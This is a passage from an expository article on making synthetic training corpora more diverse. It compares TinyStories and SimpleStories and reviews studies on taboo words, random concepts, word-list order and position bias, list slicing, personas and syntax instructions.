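| once upon a time | 59.38% | took a deep breath | 7.49% |
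| there was a little | 28.24% | the sun began to | 4.95% |
| a little girl named | 16.52% | from that day on | 4.32% |
| a time there was | 11.55% | felt a spark of | 3.71% |
| from that day on | 9.73% | felt a rush of | 3.46% |

Length doesn't explain the difference, since the stories in SimpleStories are longer, averaging 225 words against 175. But SimpleStories also repeats some phrases of its own. Besides feeling a spark or a rush, its characters often "felt the weight of" or "felt a sense of" something.

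### Setting the first word

SimpleStories contains about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Its prompts specify a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (such as secret societies), a writing style and a narrative feature (such as an inner monologue), but they don't require particular words. For half the stories, the prompt also asks for a grammar feature, and for a third, it specifies a type of author to imitate.

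The prompts also include a request to begin the story, if possible, with a word of a given part of speech and initial letter, such as a noun that starts with "p". The word can be an adjective, adverb, noun or preposition, and the program draws the letter according to letter frequencies in a reference corpus. This request affects the first token, where "Once" would otherwise be a likely choice, so the stories diverge from the start.

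The number of combinations can't explain why SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories. Its lists contain 63 themes, 48 topics, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, which make about 1.8 million combinations, far fewer than the 125 million calculated for TinyStories. Including four parts of speech and 26 letters raises the total to 188 million, about the same size. The two datasets differ more in which parts of the story the prompt controls.

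SimpleStories also repeated syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, less often than TinyStories did. For the 100 most common six-word templates, 88.9% of its stories contained at least one, compared with 100% for TinyStories. The rates per word were 0.016 and 0.026. The 100% figure is doubtful, because the study also reports that every TinyStories story contains the template in "a little girl named Lily", but one training story that Eldan and Li reprint, about a dog that attacks a snowman, doesn't contain it.

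On samples of 1,000 stories, SimpleStories had a significantly lower compression ratio and Self-BLEU score, which both indicate less repetition. GPT-4o-mini rated 200 groups of four stories and scored SimpleStories much higher for diversity of content and style, with no significant difference in simplicity. Because the same model had generated SimpleStories, its ratings may have been biased.

Finke and colleagues also tested whether the conditions in a prompt could be identified from the story. They gave GPT-4o-mini a story and the full list of options and asked it to pick the ones used in the prompt. It picked the right topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. Random guesses would be right 2% to 4% of the time. A concrete topic thus seems easier to identify from a story than an abstract theme or a style. Some errors probably come from overlapping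 options, such as "outer space" and "space exploration".

The comparison between the two corpora does not isolate the effect of the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and GPT-4o-mini might have used "once upon a time" less often even with the old template. The new prompt also changed several things at once. It usually asked for several stories in one reply, told the generator never to start two of them the same way, and supplied a list of names.

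In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) reran the TinyStories recipe with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the template, child-friendly words and story features. In a sample of 100 million tokens, the new corpus, like TinyStories, had far fewer different n-grams than ordinary web text. Changing the generator didn't remove the repetition, but the test didn't use GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show how SimpleStories would have turned out.

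They then replaced the children's words with advanced vocabulary from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and asked for stories for college-educated adults. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade, a measure of reading difficulty, rose from 2.2 to 9.6, close to the 10.7 of a collection of human-written educational web pages. But the stories were still less varied than those pages, with far fewer different n-grams.

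*Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), a corpus of children's stories in Indian languages, instead varies the template. Its program picks one of several story types and fills in a character, setting, object and theme. In the problem-solving template, for example, the character "faces a problem" involving the object. This gives the object a part in the plot, whereas a noun that only has to appear somewhere may get a passing mention.

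### Models trained on the two corpora

Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters on SimpleStories. A GPT-based judge scored 200 stories from each model for originality, coherence, grammar and quality. The largest model scored higher on all four than a 68-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, though only narrowly on grammar.

Much of that lead came from the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The SimpleStories models used one made for their corpus, with 4,096 tokens, while the TinyStories model used GPT-2's, with 50,257. When Finke and colleagues trained the same architecture on SimpleStories with each tokenizer, the custom one raised coherence by 26.7 points and quality by 27.5 on a 100-point scale. They didn't train a model on TinyStories with a tokenizer made for that corpus, so the scores are weak evidence that more varied stories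 produce better models.

The repetition shows up in the models' weights. Finke and colleagues trained two single-layer models, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, and calculated how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one. In the TinyStories model, the strongest of about 10 million connections ran from the start of a story to "once", and the connection from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all of the 100 strongest connections joined pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". The TinyStories model had also learned connections between stray characters left by encoding errors in the corpus.

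### Forbidden words

A prompt can also list words to avoid, often called taboo words. In the earlier example, the lighthouse keeper is called Elias with a probability of 0.60, Thomas with 0.30 and Maren with 0.10. If every prompt includes a ban on Elias and the other two names keep their proportions, Thomas rises to 0.75 and Maren to 0.25. The entropy of the name falls from 1.30 bits to 0.81 because only two names remain. If only half the calls include the ban, the names in the whole corpus have probabilities of 0.30, 0.525 and 0.175, and the entropy rises to 1.45 bits. Varying a ban between calls can therefore widen a corpus, although repeating the same ban in every call can narrow it, as a fixed example set can.

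Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tested taboo words and two other methods that researchers had used to get more varied text from paid human writers. Five models paraphrased sentences from six datasets, such as news articles and requests to voice assistants. The first round used a plain request. The second either repeated it or used one of these methods:

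- **Taboo words:** the prompt forbade the three words from the first round that were most typical of a category.
- **Hints:** the prompt included three unusual paraphrases from the first round as examples.
- **Chaining:** the model paraphrased unusual paraphrases from the first round instead of the original sentences.

Taboo words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the number of different three-word sequences in 29. The increases ranged from about 2% to 10%. Hints and chaining each increased the vocabulary in only about a third of cases. Forbidding random words from the earlier paraphrases usually helped less than forbidding typical ones.

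None of these gains was statistically significant, and Cegin and colleagues conclude that the models already use a rich vocabulary without such help. But the test may have been too weak to detect a gain. They ran each combination five times and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the test compared those five pairs of runs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value was 0.0625, above their threshold of 0.05. Increases in all 30 combinations, though small, are unlikely to be due to chance.

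More varied words didn't reliably produce better training data. Compared with the plain request, taboo words significantly improved a classifier based on Mistral-7B in nine of 30 cases and made it worse in two. They improved a classifier based on BERT, an older and smaller model, in one case and made it worse in three. Hints, which had little effect on vocabulary, significantly improved the Mistral classifier in 14 cases and the BERT classifier in three. Combining hints with taboo words worked less well than either method alone, perhaps because the instructions became too complicated.

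### Unrelated words before a question

Required words change what a text is about. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested words unrelated to the request. They wrote 100 questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and put each to four models 100 times, either alone or after a random word or sentence. One prompt began "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain" and then asked for fruits high in vitamin C.

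For each question, they pooled the 1,000 answers and calculated their entropy and the number of different items. The table gives the average entropy, which appears to be in bits, and the median number of items:

| Model | Question only | With a random word | With a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.85 (18 items) | 4.16 (35) | 4.16 (31) |
| Nova Pro | 4.13 (31) | 4.25 (33) | 4.21 (33) |
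| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.65 (16) | 3.69 (18) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mistral Large | 3.93 (21) | 4.08 (26) | 4.14 (28) |

All the increases were statistically significant, but most were small. A model that gave the same ten names every time would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so Claude remained close to complete repetition. Gemma nearly doubled its number of different items, but its entropy rose only from the equivalent of about 14 equally common items to 18, so most of the new items must have been rare.

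Adding more random words had no clear effect. On a second set of questions, which asked for the most popular or largest items in a category, Gemma's entropy was 4.09 with one word, 4.07 with two, 4.15 with five and 4.08 with ten. Some of these questions, such as the ten largest African countries by area, have a single correct list, so any extra variety in the answers would be mistakes. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no loss of quality but didn't measure accuracy.

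They also report that meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" worked for Gemma. But the entropies and counts they give for strings are identical to those for random words in both sets of questions. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error, so these figures are poor evidence that strings help.

### Choosing a word or receiving one

If a prompt lets a model choose words from a list, the model's preferences affect the text again. *Utilizing Large Language Models to Synthesize Product Desirability Datasets* (Hastings, Weitl-Harms and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 118 words and phrases that people use to describe their experience of a product, such as "confusing" and "high quality". GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 software reviews with each of three methods. In the first, it received ten random words and a score for how positive the review should be, then chose a word and explained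 the choice. In the second, it wrote the review before choosing a word. In the third, a program chose one word at random, and the model wrote a review to suit it.

| Method | List words used | Total length in words | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, then review | 111 | 49,131 | 4.40 | 6.72 |
| Review, then word | 108 | 76,107 | 4.73 | 6.87 |
| Word supplied by program | 118 | 128,115 | 3.73 | 6.18 |

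With the first method, the model chose "confusing" 53 times, although the word was offered only about 85 times. It also chose two words that weren't on the list, "unhelpful" and "inspirational". The third method was almost certain to use every word on the list, because the program chose the words.

The reviews with supplied words were also the least repetitive by both compression ratios. Hastings and colleagues warn that the corpora differ in size, but longer texts usually compress more, so size probably doesn't explain this result. The prompts also differed in other ways. Only the third prompt asked for the "complex nuance" of human sentiment, and it told the model that the review didn't have to contain the word.

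Even so, 79.3% of the reviews with supplied words began "I recently". As with "once upon a time", supplying a different word in each call varied the content but barely changed the opening.

### Forced words, skipped words and biased lists

Words drawn at random may not belong together. A model that has to fit "whale", "iron" and "sour" into a story for a small child may put one of them in an awkward, irrelevant sentence. In the product study, when the model chose a word before writing a review, the review tended to repeat it, as in "I chose 'high quality' because", which few customers would write unprompted.

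*SRS-Stories* (2025), a study of stories for language learners, describes methods meant to make the required words fit better. Each story has 500 to 750 words and must use every selected word at least three times. In one method, the model generates several story ideas that suit the words, picks the most interesting and writes an outline. In another, it first writes example sentences for each word, which give it natural uses to draw on. The extra steps in both methods make a large corpus more expensive to generate.

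Generators also skip some requested words. Eldan and Li trained small models to follow instructions and asked them for a story with "dive", "job" and "sorry". In the samples they print, the models with 1 million and 2.5 million parameters used none of the three words, the one with 8.3 million used two, and the one with 28 million used all three. Larger models are more reliable, but they are more likely to miss a word when the list is long. If a generator included each word 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would include every word from a list of three 94% of the time, from a list of 20 67% of the time, and from a list of 50 36% of the time. Real omissions aren't independent, and a word's place in the list can affect whether the generator skips it.

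Discarding texts with missing words could also remove some of the variety that the word list was meant to add. The generator is probably more likely to skip words that are rare or hard to fit in, so a strict filter would most often discard texts whose prompts asked for those words.

The requested words that do appear in the text reflect the choices of whoever compiled the list. About 60% of the words on the product list are positive, 20% negative and 20% neutral. When the program drew words from it at random, the reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 and 0.53 for the other two methods, which used random target scores. The list probably explains part of the difference, but GPT-4o-mini also tended to write reviews more positive than their targets with every method.

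The lists for SimpleStories contain pirates, dinosaurs, enchanted forests and lost cities, but no hospitals or farms. Finke and colleagues also added themes such as betrayal, scheming and long-term thinking for research on AI alignment. They warn that a list that works in one language may not suit another, because stories draw on local traditions.

Even a word list without obvious gaps can distort word frequencies. If a program picks every adjective with equal probability, it requests "ancient" as often as "big", though "big" is far more common in children's stories. Picking words in proportion to their frequency in real text would correct this, but more of the prompts would then ask for the same few words.

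## How the order of a word list changes the output

A word's place in the list can affect whether the model skips it. This is a form of position bias, a model's tendency to treat items differently depending on where they appear. Developers often keep word lists in alphabetical order, and a program that draws words at random may sort them again before adding them to the prompt. A word's place then depends on its spelling, so any position bias becomes a bias for or against words that start with certain letters. Shuffling the words before every call removes the link between spelling and position.

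How much the order matters depends on how the prompt uses the list. The prompt may require the model to use every word, let it pick a few words from a long list, or include only one piece of a master list that a program has split into consecutive pieces.

### When the text must use every word

Suppose a program draws ten words per call from a large master list. Coverage, the share of requested words that appear in the text, falls evenly from 95% for the first word in the prompt to 50% for the tenth. If the program alphabetises the ten words, a word that stands a fraction q of the way through the master list has, on average, 9q of the other nine words in front of it. Its average position is 1 + 9q, and its average coverage is

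95% − 45% × q.

If the program shuffles the ten words, each word is equally likely to land in any position, and its average coverage is 72.5%.

| Place in the master list | Average position when alphabetised | Coverage when alphabetised | Coverage when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 93% | 72.5% |
| 25% | 3.3 | 84% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 75% | 7.8 | 61% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 9.6 | 52% | 72.5% |

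Whether the list is shuffled or alphabetised, a text contains an average of 7.25 of the ten requested words. But with alphabetised lists, a word near the start of the alphabet appears about 1.8 times as often as one near the end. Most diversity scores would not reveal this skew. For example, the entropy of the requested words in the corpus is only about 0.02 bits lower than with shuffled lists. To find the skew, a developer has to compare how often each word appears with how often the program requested it.

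Keeping only the texts that contain all ten words would remove the skew, but only about 3% of the texts would remain if omissions were independent.

The figures in this example are invented, but position effects of this kind do occur. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five models for sentences containing between 3 and 20 given words. For each of six list lengths, they took 100 sets of words, shuffled them 20 times and measured how often the models used the word at each position. Position affected all five models, but in different directions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B used words early in the list more often, while Llama-2-7B used later words more often.

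The study reports conflicting results for the fifth model, Llama-3-8B. Its text groups the model with those that favour late words, but the chart and the sentence describing it show coverage falling from the first position to the last. For a model that does favour late words, the skew in the table would be reversed, so moving important words to the front of the list is not a safe rule for every generator.

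The task was also harder than most corpus generation, because the models had to fit unrelated words into a single sentence, which has less room for them than a story of several hundred words. GPT-3.5 included every word 98% of the time when given three words, but only 13% of the time when given fifteen.

Later studies disagree about how common position bias is. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports that included every word from a list of 10 to 500 words. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. There was almost no bias for the shortest lists. The ratio peaked for lists of 150 to 200 words, where models were clearly more likely to omit later words. Beyond 300 words, it fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models, as omissions spread over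 the whole list.

Three other studies used mixed lists of requirements, such as a tone, a sentence length and some keywords. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave five models up to 20 requirements and found preferences for both early and late items. Their score for each position is an average over all prompts with enough requirements to reach it, so the score for first place includes short lists, while the score for twentieth place comes only from the longest. If models follow requirements less often as lists grow, early positions will score better even without any position bias. The preferences for late items are therefore more convincing.

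The other two studies found little effect of position. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 shuffled requirements. The correlation between position and success averaged 0.03 in absolute value, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation in success.

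Recent models also omit far fewer words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the business-report test with models from the first half of 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that the models reached 100% accuracy with 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize didn't measure the effect of position, but a model that omits almost nothing from a ten-word list can't favor some positions much. The invented case is therefore far too pessimistic for a strong recent model. It may be more accurate for the small, cheap models that developers often use to generate large corpora.

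Order may also matter because some words are harder to use than others. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which models complied best when the hardest constraints came first. An alphabetised list orders words by spelling rather than difficulty, and two words that appear together always come in the same order.

Developers can also reduce the number of words the model omits. Li and colleagues had the model write another sentence with the missing words, merged it with the earlier text, and repeated this until every word appeared or they reached a limit. With 15 words and up to four repetitions, the share of Llama-2-7B's outputs with a missing word fell from about 96% to 3%. Discarding incomplete outputs and trying again helped much less. Li and colleagues' method needs more calls to the model, and it may leave the words that are hardest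 for the model in sentences added at the end.

### Whether the text follows the order of the list

The order of a word list can influence where each word appears in the output, even when the output contains every word. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch to repeat lists of 64 random nouns in any order. The correct answers in the training data were shuffled copies of the lists, so they didn't favour the original order. All three models still tended to start with the first noun and move forward through the list.

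An older type of network that also reads and writes from left to right behaved the same way. T5, which reads the whole list in both directions before it writes, was about equally likely to start at any point in the list. This behavior seems to come partly from processing text in one direction, as nearly all current generators do. However, these models had learned only to repeat lists, so the result doesn't show how closely a generator would follow a list when writing a story.

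Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, tested how the order of a word list affects the sentences models write from it. Their benchmark, Ordered CommonGen, contains 192 sets of four words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee". They put each set in all 24 possible orders and asked 36 models to write a sentence containing the words. With six wordings of the request, this gave 27,648 prompts that included the phrase "in the specified order" and 27,648 that did not.

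Llama-3.1-405B followed the requested order most often, in 75% of the sentences that contained all four words. Without the phrase requesting that order, it still matched the order of the list 20% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 25% of the time. If the order of the list had no influence, a sentence would match it about 4% of the time (1 in 24), or slightly more often if it repeated a word. Both models therefore matched the list several times as often as chance would predict.

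If models also follow the list's order in longer texts, an alphabetised list would tend to put "anchor" near the start of a story and "wagon" near the end. A model trained on these stories could learn this pattern. Cutting every story to a fixed length would also remove more words from the end of the alphabet than from the start.

Grammar affects how easily a model can keep to a given order. Averaged over the 36 models, sentences kept to the order verb, noun, verb, noun 55% of the time, but to the order noun, noun, verb, verb only 32% of the time. Sakai and colleagues also added a correct example to the prompt, which raised Llama-3.1-405B's rate of following the order to 88% but made most of the other models follow it less often and write less varied sentences.

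### What reshuffling adds, and when it adds nothing

Ten words can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so reshuffling them can raise the entropy of the prompts by up to 21.8 bits. This makes the corpus more diverse only if the order of the words affects the generator's output.

Shuffling a word list can by itself make a model write many different sentences, and Ordered CommonGen gives a rough idea of how many for one model, GPT-4o. Sakai and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so most of the variation among the model's answers to the same four words came from the order of the words. When the prompt left out the phrase "in the specified order", 72% of the sentences were different, or about 17 from the 24 possible orders. With the phrase, 87% were different.

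Asking GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Flash to use the listed words in a particular order reduced the overlap in wording between sentences but not their similarity in meaning, so differently worded sentences may still describe the same scene.

Some models use the words in the same order however the list is arranged. With one wording of the request, Gemma-2-2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water", so reshuffling the list added no variety. This seems most likely when the text is short and a few words suggest one familiar scene, because there is then one obvious sentence to write. A list with "dog", "invoice" and "violin" doesn't suggest an obvious sentence.

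People also reorder the words they are given. In *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation*, Zhang, Bollegala and Peng (2023) compared the order in which human writers received a set of words with the order in their sentences. They found a rank correlation of 0.328, which they call weak. A random order scored almost the same, 0.327, so the writers apparently ignored the order they were given. The random score was this high because the calculation took the best match among several sentences.

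The same study suggests that arbitrary orders can make sentences worse. The researchers trained BART-large, a small older model, on words listed in the order they appear in human sentences. Its sentences scored 35.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human text, when the words came in the human order, and 18.9 when they came in random order. The training probably taught the model to rely on the order, so the loss may be much smaller for a current assistant. The result doesn't support alphabetising the list, since alphabetical order is as arbitrary as random order.

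The effect that reshuffling can have depends on what else changes between calls. If the program draws ten new words at random from a thousand each time, the choice of words already has about 78 bits of entropy, and two calls will almost never use the same set. If every prompt contains the same list, the order of the words may be the only difference between prompts.

### When the model picks from a long list

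A prompt that asks the model to choose from a long list usually contains the same list every time. If the list is alphabetised, the same words are always at the top.

Suppose a model must build a story around one word from a list of ten, and it picks the first word 28% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. If the list is always in alphabetical order and starts with "anchor", 28% of the stories are built around "anchor", and the choice of word has an entropy of 3.14 bits. If the program randomly reshuffles the list for each call, the model still favours the first word just as strongly, but that word varies. Across many calls, each word is therefore chosen 10% of the time, and the entropy rises to 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten words.

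Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how an item's position in a list affected whether two older models selected it. They asked each model to select three items from lists of 5 to 26 letters or numbers, 1,000 times for every combination of settings. GPT-3.5-turbo often returned the first three items in order, which would happen by chance about once in 700 tries for a list of ten. Claude Instant 1.2 rarely did so and tended to avoid the first item in short lists.

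GPT-3.5-turbo also copied the first three items more often when a single request asked it both to choose and to return the choice in a strict data format. Moving the formatting to a second request reduced this copying by 37% to 81%. Many pipelines ask for formatted output, so they may increase the bias without their developers noticing.

Both models also chose some letters more often than others, regardless of their position in the list. Claude Instant almost never chose certain letters from long lists. Shuffling can't remove these biases, but it makes them detectable. With a fixed alphabetical list, a developer who sees "anchor" too often can't tell whether the generator chooses it because of the word itself or because of its position.

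*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies how models choose songs from a list. In one condition, the list ran from the most popular song to the least, so a preference for popular songs looked the same as a preference for the top of the list. The paper suggests reversing the order to separate the two. In another condition, the 48 songs were shuffled, and most models chose about equally from all positions, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early ones.

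Results from *CCD-Bench* (2025) make it plausible that position matters most when a model has no strong preference. The benchmark had 17 models choose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with each answer representing a different cultural region. If position had no effect, an answer would be in first place in 10% of the cases in which a model chose it. The figure was 15.6% for the answer representing Confucian Asia, and being listed first helped the answers for nine of the ten regions. Position had the least effect on the answers that models chose most often, such as the one for Nordic Europe. A model that has to pick a noun for a story may have little reason to prefer one to another, so position could have more influence on its choice.

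The bias can also grow as the list gets longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested open models from four families on questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 options. As the number of options rose, the models' choices shifted towards the start of the list, and they more often missed correct answers placed late. The shift persisted when the researchers reversed the numbers attached to the options, so it wasn't just a preference for low numbers. Accuracy also fell overall, but adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text didn't reproduce that loss, which suggests that the number of options matters more than the length of the prompt.

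Two remedies each raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. One presented the options in several shuffled orders and combined the answers. The other divided the options into small groups and then compared the choices from each group. Combining answers doesn't suit someone building a corpus, because it would favour the most typical choice. But each call can use a new order or a short random selection, as in the study of software reviews, where the model was offered ten words at a time from a list of 118.

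Lin and colleagues studied questions with right answers, whereas a model writing a story can use any word on the list. Their results are good evidence that long lists can strengthen position bias, but they don't predict how strongly that bias would affect a free choice of words.

### When the program cuts a master list into slices

Another common design goes through a master list in order, with words 1 to 10 in the first prompt, 11 to 20 in the second, and so on. This way, the program requests every word equally often. But if the list is alphabetical, each prompt contains words that are spelled alike, which are often related.

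One slice of an alphabetical list might contain "sail", "sailboat", "sailor", "salad", "sale", "salmon", "salt", "same", "sand" and "sandal". Most stories from this prompt will be set by the sea. "Sail" and "sailboat" add little to "sailor", since a story about a sailor is likely to mention sailing anyway. Another slice might include "unable", "uncertain", "uneven", "unfair", "unhappy" and "unkind", and its stories will probably be gloomy. Because "sailor" and "unfair" are in different slices, no story in the corpus has to include both.

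Suppose the master list has 1,000 words and the developer wants 100,000 stories. Fixed slices of ten words produce 100 prompts, each of which the program sends 1,000 times. Only 4,500 of the 499,500 possible word pairs (about 0.9%) ever appear in the same prompt, and each of those appears 1,000 times. If the program instead shuffles the whole list before each pass and then slices it, it still requests every word 1,000 times, but each pair appears together about nine times on average.

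| How the program cuts the list | Requests per word | Pairs that ever meet | Related words grouped by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetised, same slices in every pass | 1,000 | 0.9% | Yes |
| Shuffled once, same slices in every pass | 1,000 | 0.9% | No |
| Reshuffled before each pass | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | No |

A single shuffle separates "sail" from "sailor", but each word still always appears with the same nine others. Shuffling the words within each slice doesn't help, because each slice still contains the same words. However many stories the corpus contains, differences between the 100 sets of words can add at most 6.6 bits to its entropy.

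This effect doesn't depend on position bias. It would be as large for a generator that always used every word, so the case for shuffling is strongest when the list is sliced. Counting how often pairs of requested words occur in the same text would reveal the problem, but counting single words wouldn't, because every word would be as common as intended.

Alphabetical slices can also make coverage harder to measure. A program that searches for the letters "sail" will count that word as present when the text contains only "sailor", unless it looks for whole words. Generators also have trouble with compound words. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 of them, it split 42%, for example turning "courthouse" into "court" and "house". It used 58% correctly, compared with 92% of other words. An alphabetical slice with both "court" and "courthouse" might make the two even easier to confuse.

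Jaroslawicz and colleagues avoided some of these problems by first reducing the different forms of a word to a single entry and removing words very close in meaning to others. The same steps would make any master list more useful, but words such as "unfair" and "unhappy" could still end up side by side.

### How to test the two orders directly

No published experiment appears to have compared alphabetised and shuffled word lists for generating a corpus. For slices, counting shows which words can appear in the same slice, but nobody seems to have measured how much alphabetical order reduces the variety of the texts. For the other two uses, the evidence for shuffling is indirect and comes from single sentences, business reports and multiple-choice questions.

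Alphabetising a master list determines both which words appear together in a prompt and the order in which the prompt lists them. A direct test would have to separate these two choices. The program could divide the list among prompts either alphabetically or at random, and then either alphabetise or shuffle the words within each prompt. The four resulting corpora should use the same template, generator and number of requests for each word. Since models differ in the direction of their bias, the test should be repeated with several generators, including a strong recent model and a small, cheap one.

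A fifth corpus, with the words in reverse alphabetical order, would show whether position is the cause. If "violin" is missing from more texts than "apple" in both orders, "violin" is probably harder to use. If "apple" is missing more often when the order is reversed, position is the cause.

The researcher would then measure coverage for each word and list position, where each word appears in the text, and how many pairs of words occur together, along with the usual scores for wording, grammar and meaning. When the model picks words from the list, the main measure would be the entropy of its choices. The test also needs a control that repeats the same prompt.

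If the omissions were independent, a researcher would need only about 1,500 texts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 97% coverage at the first position and 95% at the last, at the usual 5% significance level. To keep the omissions closer to independent, it would be better to use 1,500 different sets of words once each than 15 sets a hundred times each. Comparing the fixed slices would take more texts, since each slice counts as only one observation.

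## Personas, style instructions and random seeds

A word list mainly changes what a text mentions. Developers can also vary the writer's persona, the grammar of the text or how the generator picks an idea.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of a person whose point of view the generator should take. For each call, a program can draw a new persona from a collection such as PersonaHub, which contains a billion descriptions written by language models.

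Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether the detail in these descriptions matters. They paired 100 creative-writing requests with 100 PersonaHub personas, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers. For a coarse version, they kept only the first clause, "a PR manager". They also ran every condition with a length limit, based on the length of a human answer to the same request. The table gives compression ratios for words and for parts of speech, and lower numbers mean more diversity:

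| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B, words | Llama-3.3-70B, parts of speech | DeepSeek-V3, words | DeepSeek-V3, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.36 | 5.50 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.30 | 5.01 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.27 | 4.90 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 2.29 | 4.95 |
| Coarse persona, length limit | 2.51 | 5.06 | 2.24 | 4.78 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 5.04 | 2.20 | 4.71 |

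Coarse personas increased diversity about as much as detailed ones. A length limit alone increased it more than either kind of persona for Llama, and about as much for DeepSeek. Much of the apparent gain in grammatical variety from detailed personas disappeared when length was limited. The improvement in part-of-speech ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for Llama and from 0.60 to 0.24 for DeepSeek. The smaller gains in variety of wording were the same with and without the limit.

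Personas had less effect when the request was detailed. The longer the request, the more similar DeepSeek's answers were with coarse and detailed personas, though the correlation was only 0.36.

Personas can probably increase diversity more than this experiment suggests when a pipeline repeats one request. Each score covers 100 answers to 100 different requests, so the answers would have varied even without personas. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-4-31B answer open-ended requests 50 times each. Using five random personas raised the Vendi score, which behaves like a count of distinct answers, from 1.39 to 2.17.

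Choosing personas that were unlike one another increased diversity further. Moon and colleagues had a model rewrite personas repeatedly and kept those whose embeddings were far from the rest. A program then picked the five whose closest pair was as far apart as possible, which raised the Vendi score to 2.81. When the model had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, random personas raised a measure of diversity only from 1.42 to 1.54, but personas chosen this way raised it to 2.53. The average usefulness rating fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08.

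### Style and syntax

Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, varied personas and grammar separately. They had six models write 118,098 search queries for Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. For each query, a model received a list of search settings, such as a make, a maximum price and a search radius, and had to put them into a shopper's words. A parser, a small model trained on these pairs of settings and queries, could then turn people's queries into settings.

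The plain prompt contained only the settings and a general instruction. Others added one or more of the following:

- **Personality:** cues for up to five traits, such as hedging for an anxious shopper.
- **Demographics:** a British location and 3 to 15 characteristics of people who live there.
- **Adjectives:** optional words such as "sleek" or "decent".
- **Syntax:** a grammatical form, such as a noun phrase, bare keywords or a question, with two examples.

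For any one generator, every type of prompt used the same search settings. The table gives Self-BLEU scores, for which lower numbers mean less repetition:

| Generator | Plain | Personality | Demographics | Syntax | Personality, adjectives and syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
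| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the six generators, syntax instructions lowered Self-BLEU from 0.59 to 0.57, while personality cues raised it to 0.61. The improvement from syntax instructions came almost entirely from Gemini and Claude. None of the instructions had much effect on the diversity of GPT-5.4's text, and all of them made Hunyuan's and Qwen3's text more repetitive. Developers can't assume that a prompt that increases diversity with one generator will do so with another.

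The ranking also depends on the measure. In samples of 100,000 tokens, the demographic prompt produced 2,615 different words and the personality prompt 2,582, compared with 1,858 for the syntax prompt and 1,799 for the plain prompt. Personas widened the vocabulary, while syntax instructions mainly varied the phrasing. Personality cues also lengthened the queries from 15 words to 21, which may have raised their Self-BLEU scores.

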